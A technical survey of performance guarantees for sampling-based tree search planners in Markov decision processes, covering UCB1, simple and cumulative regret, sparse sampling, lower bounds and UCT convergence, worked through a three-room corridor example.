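# Performance guarantees for sampling-based tree search planners under compute limits

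## What a planner computes and how its performance is measured

A tree search planner is a program that chooses its next action by simulating possible futures. It starts from the current situation, tries sequences of actions in a model of the world, and records how well each one turns out. In sampling-based search, the model returns outcomes at random, so the planner works from a sample of possible futures. Programs of this type play several board games at superhuman level, and engineers also use them for scheduling and other planning problems.

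Theorems about artificial agents often assume an exact planner, which always returns an action with the highest expected reward under the agent's model. Such a theorem might prove that the agent will explore its surroundings thoroughly, or will keep the chance of an accident below a fixed limit. In practice, agents have a limited compute budget. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, ran 800 simulations per move during training, which took 40 milliseconds in chess and 200 in Go. Fixed budgets remain normal practice. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes AlphaZero-type training in which the search runs until it has used up its simulations, and the program then picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to how often the search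 visited each option. The question is how much of the theorem's guarantee still holds when a search of 800 simulations replaces the exact planner.

### The model

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, use the standard formal setting, a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. For each state s and action a, it specifies a reward R(s, a) and a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, for each step of delay.

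A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state, possibly at random. Its value in state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on that an agent collects by following it:

V^π(s) = E( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … )

The Q-function gives the value of taking action a first and following π from the next state s′ onwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E( V^π(s′) )

V∗ and Q∗ denote the highest values that any policy can reach. An exact planner picks the action with the largest Q∗.

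Suppose, for example, that an agent starts in the first of three rooms in a corridor and can stop or go on in each room. Stopping gives a reward of 0.4 and ends the run. Going on from the first or second room gives no reward. The agent reaches the next room with probability 0.9; otherwise the floor gives way and the run ends. Going on from the third room gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

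One can solve such a problem by working backward from the last room. Going is worth 1 in the third room. In the second room it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, where one factor of 0.9 accounts for the floor and the other for the discount. In the first room it is worth 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.656, so the best policy is to go every time.

| Room | Stop | Go, with the best choices afterwards | Go, with coin flips afterwards |
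|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.656 | 0.392 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.567 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows the results for a planner that estimates the value of "go" by playing at random from the next room onwards. In the first room it values "go" at 0.392, slightly less than 0.4, so it stops. More simulations don't help, because they only bring the estimate closer to 0.392.

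Depth matters too. If the planner looks two steps ahead, the best plan it can find through "go" is to stop in the second room, worth 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.324, and again it stops at once. Three steps are enough in the corridor. In a process without an end, the discount factor determines how deep a planner has to look. If no single reward exceeds Rmax, everything after step H is worth at most γ^H × Rmax/(1 − γ). The effective horizon is the smallest H for which this remainder drops to the tolerated error ε:

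H = ln( Rmax / (ε(1 − γ)) ) / ln(1/γ), rounded up

With Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 688 steps for γ = 0.99. With two actions available at each step, there are already about 17.6 trillion possible action sequences over 44 steps.

### One state in, one action out

For large problems, engineers rarely have a table of transition probabilities, but they usually have a simulator. In this literature the simulator is called a generative model, a term that here has nothing to do with programs that generate text or images. The planner submits a state and an action, and the generative model returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state. Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* also requires the queries to be independent. In the corridor, the query "first room, go" returns a reward of 0 and "second room" about nine times in ten, and otherwise a reward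 of 0 and "end". Kearns and colleagues place this kind of access between full knowledge of the probabilities and a single irreversible run through the world. A planner with a simulator can return to a state and try another action, which an agent that has fallen through the floor can't do.

Simulators differ in which states a planner can query. RL Theory's *Online Planning*, a set of lecture notes, distinguishes simulators that allow queries at any state, only at states they have already returned, or only at their current state, with the option to reset to the start. A search that runs every simulation forward from the agent's present state needs only the third kind.

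The classical approach to an MDP computes a whole policy in advance, which is infeasible when there are too many states to list. Tree search plans one decision at a time. It receives a state, queries the simulator, returns an action, and repeats this at the next state. Kearns and colleagues conclude that "a planning algorithm is itself simply a policy", which simplifies much of the later theory. The policy may be random and take a lot of computation to evaluate, but it has a value function, so we can measure how far its value falls below V∗. RL Theory calls a planner δ-sound if, in every MDP and from every state, the policy it induces loses at most δ against the optimum. The planner's query cost is the largest number of simulator calls it ever makes for one decision.

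Errors in single decisions add up over a run, and the arithmetic is simple. The second lecture of RL Theory's *Online Planning* shows that if the planner's choice in every state costs at most ε on average, measured in Q∗, the resulting policy loses at most ε/(1 − γ). Sampling can also go badly wrong now and then. Suppose the planner picks an action within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − ζ, and let Qmax be the largest optimal value. The loss is then at most

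(ε + 2ζ Qmax) / (1 − γ)

For rewards between 0 and 1, Qmax is at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and with ε and ζ both at 0.01, the bound is 2.1, and the maximum possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same error rates, the bound is 201, which exceeds the maximum possible value of 100 and so rules out nothing. Nearly all of the 201 comes from the 1% chance of a bad decision. These lemmas concern expected reward, so they do not by themselves guarantee a safety property such as never entering a certain state, which can fail through errors that hardly change the value.

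### Bandits and the UCB1 rule

A planner limited to 800 simulations must decide which actions to simulate. The simplest version of this problem has only one decision and is called the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) considers K arms. Each play of arm i gives a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn from a fixed distribution with an unknown mean μᵢ. The gap Δᵢ is μ∗ − μᵢ, where μ∗ is the highest mean. At the root of a search tree, the arms are the available actions and the plays are the simulations.

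Their rule UCB1 computes an index for every arm and plays the arm whose index is highest. After t plays in all, s of them on a given arm, that arm's index is

average reward so far + √( 2 ln t / s )

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the rule plays an arm more often and grows slowly while the rule plays other arms, so an unlucky start never excludes an arm permanently.

The size of the bonus comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality. For s independent draws between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is below the true mean by c or more is at most exp(−2sc²), and the same bound applies to errors in the other direction. Setting c equal to the UCB1 bonus makes the exponent −4 ln t and the bound t⁻⁴, which is one in a hundred million after a hundred plays. The index is therefore an upper bound on the arm's mean with very high probability, which explains the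 name "upper confidence bound".

A bound on wasted plays follows in a few lines. UCB1 plays an inferior arm only when at least one of three things has happened: the best arm's average has fallen below its mean by more than the bonus, the inferior arm's average has risen above its mean by more than the bonus, or the inferior arm has so few plays that twice its bonus still exceeds the gap. The last is impossible once the arm has 8 ln n/Δ² plays, with n the total number of plays. The first two are so improbable that together they add only a small constant. The expected number of plays of an inferior arm with gap Δ is therefore at most

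8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

All this depends on each arm having a fixed mean. Auer and colleagues assume only that an arm's expected reward, given its earlier rewards, stays the same, which is a weaker condition than full independence. Inside a search tree, that expected reward generally changes. In the corridor, "go" has a mean of 0.392 while the search below it is still random, and the mean climbs towards 0.656 as that search improves. The rewards reaching the upper nodes are therefore not independent draws around a fixed number. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) centres on this difficulty.

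### Simple and cumulative regret

UCB1 is designed to keep cumulative regret low. Cumulative regret is the sum, over all n plays, of the difference between the best mean and the mean of the arm played. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) contrast this with simple regret, which is the difference between the best mean and the mean of the single arm that the procedure recommends after its last play. In their examples, cumulative regret matters in a trial of treatments for a severe disease, because every patient given an inferior treatment counts. Simple regret matters to a cosmetics company testing face creams before a launch, because the company cares only about the quality of the cream it finally sells.

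A planner is in the same position as the company, because simulating a bad outcome takes as much computing time as simulating a good one. In *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, Feldman and Domshlak (2012) argue against cumulative regret as a planning objective because the rewards collected in simulation are fictitious. They define simple regret for MDPs as Q∗ of the best action minus Q∗ of the chosen one. Stopping in the first room of the corridor has a simple regret of 0.256. Their definition assumes optimal play from the next step on, but a real planner repeats its error at later steps, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) above accounts for that repetition.

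One might expect an algorithm that is good by one measure to be good by the other. Up to a point it is: recommending each arm with a probability equal to its share of the plays gives an expected simple regret of exactly the expected cumulative regret divided by n. But Bubeck and colleagues also prove a limit in the opposite direction. Take any procedure whose expected cumulative regret grows no faster than ln n, the best possible rate, for all arms that pay either 0 or 1. Then for any three or more such arms with distinct success probabilities below 1, there is an ordering of the arms for which the expected simple regret falls no faster than a power of 1/n. Playing all arms in rotation and recommending the one with the best average does better in the long run, with an expected simple regret of at most

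Σ Δᵢ exp( −Δᵢ² ⌊n/K⌋ )

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. This falls exponentially. The proof turns on bad luck. The best arm may happen to pay 0 every time, with a probability that is exponentially small in the number of times it was played, and a procedure with low cumulative regret soon stops playing arms that look bad. With only about ln n plays to correct the impression, the probability of a lasting mistake shrinks like a power of n.

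Some rules for pure exploration use a budget better than rotation does. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes one called Successive Rejects, which runs in K − 1 phases. Its simple regret is of order exp(−cn/(G ln K)), where c is a constant and G is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the inferior arms.

UCB1 may still be the right choice at 800 simulations. Bubeck and colleagues warn that their lower bound is informative only for very large n. In their experiments with 20 arms, UCB-based sampling did better than rotation at moderate budgets, because rotation spreads its plays evenly over all the arms. With 800 simulations and 20 actions, each action gets only 40. The theory of simple regret is also less settled than that of cumulative regret, and *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls simple regret the least understood measure in pure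 exploration.

### What a guarantee covers

A bound can hold for every problem in a class, or it can depend on features of the particular problem. The rotation rule has a bound of each type. With two arms and 800 plays, its worst-case expected simple regret is at most 2√(K ln K/(n + K)), or about 0.083. If the gap between the two arms is 0.1, the problem-dependent formula above gives 0.0018, which is about 45 times smaller. But the gap is unknown when planning starts, so there is no way to tell in advance which figure applies. With 20 arms the worst-case bound rises to 0.54, over half the reward scale. Part of that may be slack in the analysis, since the known lower limit for any algorithm, (1/20)√(K/n), is only about 0.008. The worst case is much harsher when planning over many steps. Kearns and colleagues show that for any near-optimal planner that has only a simulator, there is some MDP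 on which the number of simulator calls is exponential in the effective horizon.

Guarantees also differ in when they begin to apply. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that cumulative regret must grow at least logarithmically, and found policies that reach the optimal rate as n goes to infinity. Auer and colleagues improved on this with a bound that holds after any number of plays, but even such a bound can be uninformative at a given budget. With n = 800 and a gap of 0.1, the UCB1 formula limits the inferior arm to about 5,350 plays, which is more than the total number of plays. The bound drops below n only at about 7,100 plays. UCB1 may well perform adequately long before then, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

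An asymptotic guarantee offers even less protection. Suppose an algorithm plays the first arm 10¹⁰⁰ times, discards the results, and then follows Lai and Robbins's policy. Its cumulative regret is optimal down to the leading constant, because 10¹⁰⁰ is fixed and becomes negligible beside ln n as n grows without limit. But at any budget a computer could run, the algorithm has tried only one arm. If that arm is "stop" in the corridor, and the algorithm recommends the arm it has played most, its simple regret is 0.256 after either 800 or 800 trillion simulations.

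UCT is a widely used method that applies UCB1 at every node of a search tree. Feldman and Domshlak cite work by Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showing that the number of samples UCT needs before its regret bounds become meaningful can be hyper-exponential in the planning horizon.

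## Sparse sampling and the price of a worst-case guarantee

Sparse sampling, the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, has a guarantee that holds in every MDP with a finite set of actions and bounded rewards. It has two parameters, a width C and a depth H, and with k actions available it works as follows:

1. From the current state, query the simulator C times for each action. This gives kC next states.
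2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue until the tree is H levels deep.
3. Give every state at the bottom the value 0.
4. Work back up the tree. The estimated value of an action is its reward plus γ times the average value of the C next states sampled for it. The estimated value of a state is the largest estimate among its actions.
5. At the root, return the action with the largest estimate.

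In symbols, with V̂₀ = 0 and the sum running over the C sampled next states s′:

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = R(s, a) + (γ/C) Σ V̂ₕ₋₁(s′)

V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q̂ₕ(s, a)

In the three-room corridor from the previous section, with C = 3 and H = 3, two of the three "go" samples from the first room could reach the second room while the floor gives way in the other. The planner then samples "go" three times from each copy of the second room. If all three samples from one copy reach the third room, where "go" gives a reward of 1, that copy gets the value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If only two of the three samples from the other copy reach it, that copy gets 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The value of "go" at the root is then 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.45, which is more than the 0.4 for stopping, so the planner chooses "go".

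The estimate is well below the true value of 0.656, but more samples would bring it closer. Unlike the planner that chose actions at random after the first decision, sparse sampling takes the maximum over actions at every state in the tree, so its estimates approach the value of optimal play.

### Why the number of states drops out

Building the tree takes kC + (kC)² + … + (kC)^H simulator calls, which is 258 in the example. The number of states doesn't appear in this sum, but it could still affect the total if larger problems needed a larger C.

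The planner only needs to estimate the average value of the next state. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality bounds the error of an average using only the number of draws and the range of the values, so the number of possible next states is irrelevant. If a billion next states are equally likely, a sample of a few thousand represents the distribution very poorly because it misses nearly all of them, but the same bound applies to the estimate of the average.

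Kearns and colleagues compare sparse sampling with value iteration, the classical method, which repeatedly updates a table holding a value for every state. Value iteration's running time grows linearly with the number of states and with the horizon. Sparse sampling's running time doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose no reward exceeds Rmax in absolute value, and choose a tolerance ε. Set

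λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4 and Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ)

H = log_γ(λ/Vmax), rounded up

C = (Vmax²/λ²) × ( 2H ln(kH Vmax²/λ²) + ln(Rmax/λ) )

Theorem 1 of Kearns and colleagues states that, with these settings, the value of the planner's policy is within ε of V∗ in every state, and each decision takes time of order (kC)^H. The planner samples at random, but the guarantee holds without the qualifier "with high probability" because a policy's value already averages over the random samples.

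The proof tracks how errors propagate from the leaves of the tree to the root. For example, with γ = 0.9, two actions, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, Vmax is 10 and λ is 0.00025.

Even if the planner knew the true optimal value of every state it sampled, its estimate for an action would still be slightly off, because it averages only C draws. The probability that this error exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²C/Vmax²). Shen, in *Theoretical Analysis of A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning*, points out that the bound should have a factor of 2 in front, since the average can err in both directions. This correction raises C by only about 0.01% in the example.

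In fact the planner has only its own estimates from the level below. Let αₙ be a bound on the error of the estimates n levels above the bottom. At the bottom the planner assigns the value 0, which can be wrong by Vmax, so α₀ = Vmax. One level up, the new sampling error adds to the old error and discounting shrinks the total:

αₙ₊₁ = γ(λ + αₙ)

After H levels the initial error has shrunk to γ^H Vmax, and H is just large enough to make this at most λ. The sampling errors form a geometric series that sums to at most λ/(1 − γ), or 0.0025 in the example, however deep the tree is.

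This works only if none of the sampling errors in the tree exceeds λ. The chance that at least one of them does is at most the sum of the separate chances, a step called the union bound. With about (kC)^H estimates, the sum is

(kC)^H × exp(−λ²C/Vmax²)

Increasing C widens the tree and so adds estimates that could fail. However, the number of estimates grows only as a power of C, while the chance that each one fails falls exponentially in C. The C in the theorem is large enough to bring the product of that number and that chance down to δ = λ/Rmax.

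When all goes well, the planner may underrate the best action by λ/(1 − γ) and overrate another by the same amount, so its choice costs at most 2λ/(1 − γ). With probability δ the choice may be as bad as possible and cost up to 2Vmax. The average loss per decision is therefore at most

β = 2λ/(1 − γ) + 2δVmax = 4λ/(1 − γ)

which is 0.01 in the example.

The last step uses the rule from the previous section that an average loss of β per decision lowers the value of the whole policy by at most β/(1 − γ). The proof starts with an agent that follows the planner for its first j decisions and then switches to the optimal policy. Following the planner for one more decision changes only the choice made j steps in the future, which lowers the agent's value by at most γ^j β. Adding these losses over all j gives β(1 + γ + γ² + …) = β/(1 − γ). In the example, a loss of 0.01 per decision becomes 0.1 over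 the run, which is exactly ε. So one of the two factors of 1 − γ in λ covers the errors that add up inside a tree, and the other covers the errors that add up over successive decisions.

### The price in simulator calls

For the example, the formulas give a depth of 101 and a width of about 8.6 trillion samples per action. The tree then needs about 10¹³³⁷ simulator calls for one decision.

Sparse sampling builds its whole tree regardless of what it finds, so running it at the theorem's settings would take this many calls even in a corridor with three rooms. The proof requires every estimate in the tree to be accurate, including those near the bottom that barely affect the root, so good decisions don't necessarily require this many calls. A much smaller C and H may work well, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

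Relaxing the tolerance doesn't make the guarantee practical either. Kearns and colleagues suggest that a user with fixed computing time could start with a large ε and lower it until time runs out. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can fall more than 10 short of the optimal value, so every policy already satisfies ε = 10, yet the formulas still give about 10⁵⁰¹ calls for that tolerance.

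No planner with the same guarantee can avoid all of this computation. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth H, where each node is a state and the two actions lead deterministically to the left and right children. One leaf, chosen at random, gives a reward of Rmax, and all other rewards are zero. Nothing indicates where the reward is until the planner queries that leaf, so a planner at the root has to search a substantial share of the 2^H leaves. They set H = log_γ ε, the depth at which a reward of 1 is worth ε at the root. Any planner that has only a simulator and comes within ε of the optimum in every MDP must therefore make on the order of 2^H simulator calls in some MDP.

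| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse sampling: depth | 101 | 1,742 |
| Sparse sampling: samples per action | 8.6 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Sparse sampling: calls per decision | about 10¹³³⁷ | about 10³⁶⁰²⁹ |
| Hidden-leaf tree: depth | about 22 | about 229 |
| Hidden-leaf tree: leaves | about 4 million | about 10⁶⁹ |

(Two actions, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1 throughout.)

The figure of 4 million is an order-of-magnitude estimate because the theorem leaves out a constant. A reward 22 steps away is worth 0.098 at the root, so a planner that never finds it is still within 0.1 of the optimum. A reward 20 steps away is worth 0.122, so the planner has to reach it in about 18% of runs to stay within 0.1. Its best strategy is to use all its calls to search one half of the remaining leaves and move into the other half if it finds nothing. This takes about 44,000 calls per decision, which a fast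 simulator could supply.

The example becomes much harder if the hidden leaf leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The planner then can't ignore that leaf unless it lies at the effective horizon of 44 steps, where the tree has 17.6 trillion leaves. At γ = 0.99, even the original example needs more calls than any computer could make, although accounting for the missing constant might reduce the figure of 10⁶⁹ by a factor of 1,000.

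So at γ = 0.99 and this tolerance, no planner that relies on a simulator alone can guarantee its performance in every MDP with a feasible amount of computation. This limit implies little about any particular problem, because in most problems people care about, intermediate rewards or similarities between states give some indication of where to look. The hidden-leaf MDP also has about as many states as the planner needs simulator calls, so value iteration would do no worse there, and the argument doesn't apply to problems with few states.

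### Ways to make the tree smaller

The first of several ways Kearns and colleagues offer to reduce computation is to sample less at deeper levels, where discounting reduces the effect of errors. With γ^(2i) C samples per action at depth i, they report only a small increase in error and a running time equal to the square root of the original. The square root describes the dominant factor, but the logarithmic factor in C and the number of actions don't shrink in the same way, so in the example with γ = 0.9 the count falls from 10¹³³⁷ to about 10⁸⁷⁵ rather than to its square root.

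Merging nodes at the same level that represent the same state also reduces the computation. If only N₀ states are reachable, no level of the tree has more than N₀ nodes. The corridor has four states, counting the end, so 101 levels contain at most 404 nodes. Each node still needs 17 trillion samples, for a total of about 7 × 10¹⁵ calls. That is still far too many, but it means that nearly all of the 10¹³³⁷ came from planning repeatedly for the same few states. In a deterministic problem, all C samples of an action give the same result, so the tree grows only as k^H.

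The planner can also use an estimate of the value function at the leaves instead of 0. The starting error in the recursion for αₙ is then the estimate's largest error, and the tree can be shallower. If the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth in every state, the depth falls from 101 to 57 and the number of calls falls to about 10⁷⁴⁰. Pruning branches that can't affect the decision also helps, and a later variant, forward search sparse sampling, builds on such pruning.

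None of the sampling schedules that Kearns and colleagues tried made the running time polynomial in 1/ε. The lower bound is polynomial in 1/ε for a fixed γ. At γ = 0.9 it grows as (1/ε)^6.6, so halving ε multiplies it by about 96. The running time of sparse sampling grows as (1/ε)^O(log 1/ε), and halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies it by about 10¹⁶³. Kearns and colleagues left the gap between the lower bound and this running time as an open problem.

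### A polynomial bound

The gap arises because sparse sampling needs about four times as many samples at every node, and a deeper tree, to halve the error ε. Since the number of samples per node, C, grows roughly as 1/ε² and the depth, H, as ln(1/ε), C^H grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

Beck, Jentzen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations*, avoid this with a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo. Let Qₙ be the values found by looking n steps ahead. One can write Qₙ as a rough first estimate plus a series of corrections:

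Qₙ = Q₀ + (Q₁ − Q₀) + (Q₂ − Q₁) + … + (Qₙ − Qₙ₋₁)

The later corrections take a lot of computation because they require long lookahead, but they are also small. A rough average over a few samples is enough for them, so the planner can use large samples only for the early terms, which take little computation. The basic sample size M can then stay fixed while the depth grows. The total computation is at most of order (3M)ⁿ with n proportional to ln(1/ε), which is polynomial in 1/ε. The result holds for state spaces of any size, including continuous ones, as long as the number of actions is finite and γ stays fixed.

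This answers the question about the rate of growth, but the polynomial is enormous. For γ = 0.9 and two actions, the proof gives an exponent of about 137 even with the best choice of M, compared with 6.6 in the lower bound. By these formulas, bringing the policy within 0.1 of the optimum would take about 10⁴⁸⁰ calls. Beck and colleagues warn that the constant grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and that the method may be impractical.

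The bound also depends on the number of actions, because the method takes a maximum over all of them. *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang, 2025) removes this dependence for a modified problem in which the agent is penalized for deviating from a reference policy. The penalty turns the maximum into a smooth average over actions, which the planner can estimate by sampling actions as well as states. One version of the method needs a polynomial expected number of samples even with infinitely many actions, although in the paper's experiments it could become numerically unstable as the number of iterations grew. SmoothCruiser, an earlier planner, also uses a smoothed maximum to get a polynomial bound, for finite sets of actions.

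### Does a linear value function help?

The hidden-leaf MDP is hard because its values have no pattern. Planning might take little compute if the values followed a simple rule, usually a linear one. In the linear case, the planner receives d numerical features φ(s, a) for every state and action, and Q∗(s, a) is guaranteed to be a weighted sum of them with fixed but unknown weights. Because the planner has only d weights to find, a few well-chosen queries might seem to be enough.

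*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves a lower bound for problems that last H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. In the worst case, any planner whose policies lose at most 9/128 (about 0.07) needs a number of calls exponential in the smaller of d and H. For discounted problems, the bound is exponential in d.

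Their construction gives the planner a very large number of actions, all available in every state, and one of them is the best everywhere. The features of different actions are nearly at right angles, so learning about one action reveals almost nothing about the rest. Choosing the best action exits the tree immediately with a known reward, while any other action leads one level deeper. At the first step, the best action's value exceeds that of every other action by at least 1/4. Under the linear rule, the rewards at the last step depend slightly on which action is best, but this signal shrinks geometrically with the depth of the tree and is hard to detect in the noise. The planner can either try the actions one by one or collect enough samples at the bottom to detect the signal, and both require many samples.

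The size of the action set limits what this result shows. In the version that gives the bound above, the number of actions is about e^((d−1)/128). With 1,000 features there are about 2,450 actions, and the bound is only about 170 calls. With 10,000 features there are more than 10³³ actions, and making the required number of calls is infeasible if the horizon is also long. The result doesn't cover problems with two actions. Weisz, Szepesvári and András György later showed that an exponential bound already holds when the number of actions grows as a small power of d or H. However, the planner TensorPlan needs only a polynomial number of queries when the number of actions is fixed and the optimal state values are linear in the features.

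Stronger assumptions make planning tractable. Weisz and colleagues cite results showing polynomial complexity when the features represent the values of all policies, not just the optimal one. They also cite work by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showing that, when transitions and rewards are both deterministic, an agent that knows Q∗ is linear in d features can learn to act optimally with at most d poor episodes. In the hard example of Weisz and colleagues, only the reward at the last step is random.

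## UCT and what has been proved about its convergence

Sparse sampling samples every branch equally, including branches that soon look bad. UCT, short for "UCB applied to trees", gives more simulations to the branches that have done well so far. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) introduced it in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treating each state in the search tree as a separate bandit problem. Favoring some branches could greatly reduce computation, since a planner that could ignore half of the actions at every level of a tree D levels deep would cut its work by a factor of 2^D.

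### The algorithm

UCT starts with a tree that contains only the current state. Each simulation then has four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the planner takes the action with the highest index in each state it reaches, and the simulator returns the reward and the next state.
2. Expansion: when the simulation reaches a state outside the tree, the planner adds that state.
3. Rollout: a fixed policy, often random play, continues from the new state to the end or to a depth limit.
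4. Backup: the planner goes back along the path and updates the visit counts and the average discounted reward of each action it took.

The index is that of UCB1. For action a in state s it is

Q̂(s, a) + √( 2 ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where Q̂(s, a) is the average reward that followed action a, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the planner chose a there. An untried action has an infinite index, so the planner tries every action once before it repeats any. When time runs out, UCT returns the action with the highest average at the root.

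Here are five simulations in the three-room corridor, where stopping gives a reward of 0.4, the floor holds with probability 0.9, and γ is 0.9. In rollouts, "stop" and "go" are equally likely.

| Simulation | Index of "stop" | Index of "go" | What happens | Discounted reward | Average for "stop" | Average for "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | infinite | Stop | 0.4 | 0.4 | none |
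| 2 | 0.4 | infinite | Go; the second room joins the tree; the rollout stops there | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.577 | 1.537 | Stop | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.448 | 1.842 | Go twice; the third room joins the tree; the rollout goes on and collects 1 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0.585 |
| 5 | 1.577 | 1.762 | Go; the floor gives way | 0 | 0.4 | 0.39 |

If the budget ended here, UCT would wrongly stop in the first room. With more simulations, it chooses "go" more often in the second and third rooms, and the average for "go" in the first room rises towards 0.656. But that average will always include the second simulation's 0.36, which came from a coin flip.

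### The 2006 claim and the gap in its proof

Kocsis and Szepesvári stated their main theorem for problems that last D steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and the bonus multiplied by D. According to the theorem, the expected error of the root's value estimate is of order ln n/n after n simulations, and the probability of choosing a wrong action falls to zero like a power of 1/n. For discounted problems, they cut the search off at the effective horizon.

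The proof is by induction from the bottom of the tree upward. In a tree with one level, UCT is UCB1. At higher levels the rewards drift because the policy below keeps changing, so the proof needs two conditions. First, the expected average reward of each action must converge. Second, after t visits to a state and s plays of an action, the probability that the action's average reward differs from its limit by more than the exploration bonus must be at most t⁻⁴. If both conditions hold for the actions at one level, they should also hold one level up.

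The argument fails at the second condition. Shah and colleagues found that the proof applies a lemma for conditionally independent variables to variables that aren't conditionally independent. They also doubt that the condition can be proved another way, because it requires the probability of a large error to fall exponentially with the number of plays, and UCB doesn't achieve this even in an ordinary bandit problem with fixed means.

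The cause is the same run of bad luck that limits how fast UCB1's simple regret can fall. Suppose a state has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. If the better action gives 0 every time, UCB1 tries it only about 8 ln n times in n visits, because after that its bonus is below 0.5. The average reward in this state is then about 0.5 instead of 0.6. The probability of that many zeros in a row is about 0.4^(8 ln n) = n^(−7.3), or around 10⁻²⁹ after 10,000 visits. For 10,000 independent draws, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability of an error this large by about 10⁻⁸⁷.

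Both probabilities are negligible in practice, but the proof has to work for any number of visits, and a logarithmic bonus one level up is too small to cover errors whose probability falls only as a power of n. Jean-Yves Audibert, Rémi Munos and Szepesvári proved in 2009 that UCB's regret has this polynomial tail. *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2022) gives the typical condition for it: the best action's reward must sometimes fall below the second-best action's mean reward. Antoine Salomon and Audibert later showed that no strategy can improve on the polynomial tail unless the number of plays is known in advance.

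Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, argues informally that UCT still converges, because its exploration bonus makes it try every action infinitely often in every state it can reach. How fast it converges has not been proved.

Adaptive multistage sampling, an older method by Chang and colleagues, avoids the problem. It also uses UCB in each state, but it finishes all the sampling below an action before returning a value, so the rewards of each action don't drift. With N samples per state and a horizon of H steps, its error is of order H ln N/N. But its running time is of order (AN)^H for A actions, so two actions, 100 samples per state and three steps require about 8 million samples.

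### A larger bonus

Shah and colleagues repaired the argument by changing the algorithm. They assume only a polynomial tail: the probability that the average of s rewards misses its limit by more than z/√s is at most of order (m/z)^ξ, where m and ξ are constants. Suppose we want this probability to be at most t^(−ξ/4). Solving for z gives m t^(1/4), so the bonus must be

m t^(1/4) / √s

The factor t^(1/4) grows much faster than the √(2 ln t) in UCB1's bonus. After a million visits, t^(1/4) is about 32, while √(2 ln t) is about 5.3.

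The rest follows the analysis of UCB1. An inferior action with gap Δ gets at most about (2m/Δ)²√n plays, compared with a multiple of ln n under UCB1. Inferior actions therefore take up a fraction of order 1/√n of all plays, which lowers the average reward by a similar amount. The state's average reward then also has a polynomial tail, with the exponent reduced from ξ to ξ/4 − 1 and a larger m. This tail is the condition required at the next level up, so the same argument applies at each level up to the root.

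Each level reduces the exponent ξ by more than three quarters, so ξ must be large at the leaves. With three levels, it must exceed 148 there, and each further level more than quadruples this minimum. Independent bounded rewards satisfy the condition for every ξ, so ξ can be as large as necessary, but a larger ξ generally requires a larger m.

The resulting theorem covers a tree of fixed depth H whose leaves get their values from a given estimate of V∗. If that estimate is wrong by at most ε₀, then after n simulations

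| E(estimate at the root) − V∗ | ≤ γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

The first term is the leaf error after H steps of discounting. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, it is about 35% of ε₀, and more simulations do not reduce it. The second term is the search error. The theorem bounds the error in the estimated value of the current state, not the simple regret of the chosen action.

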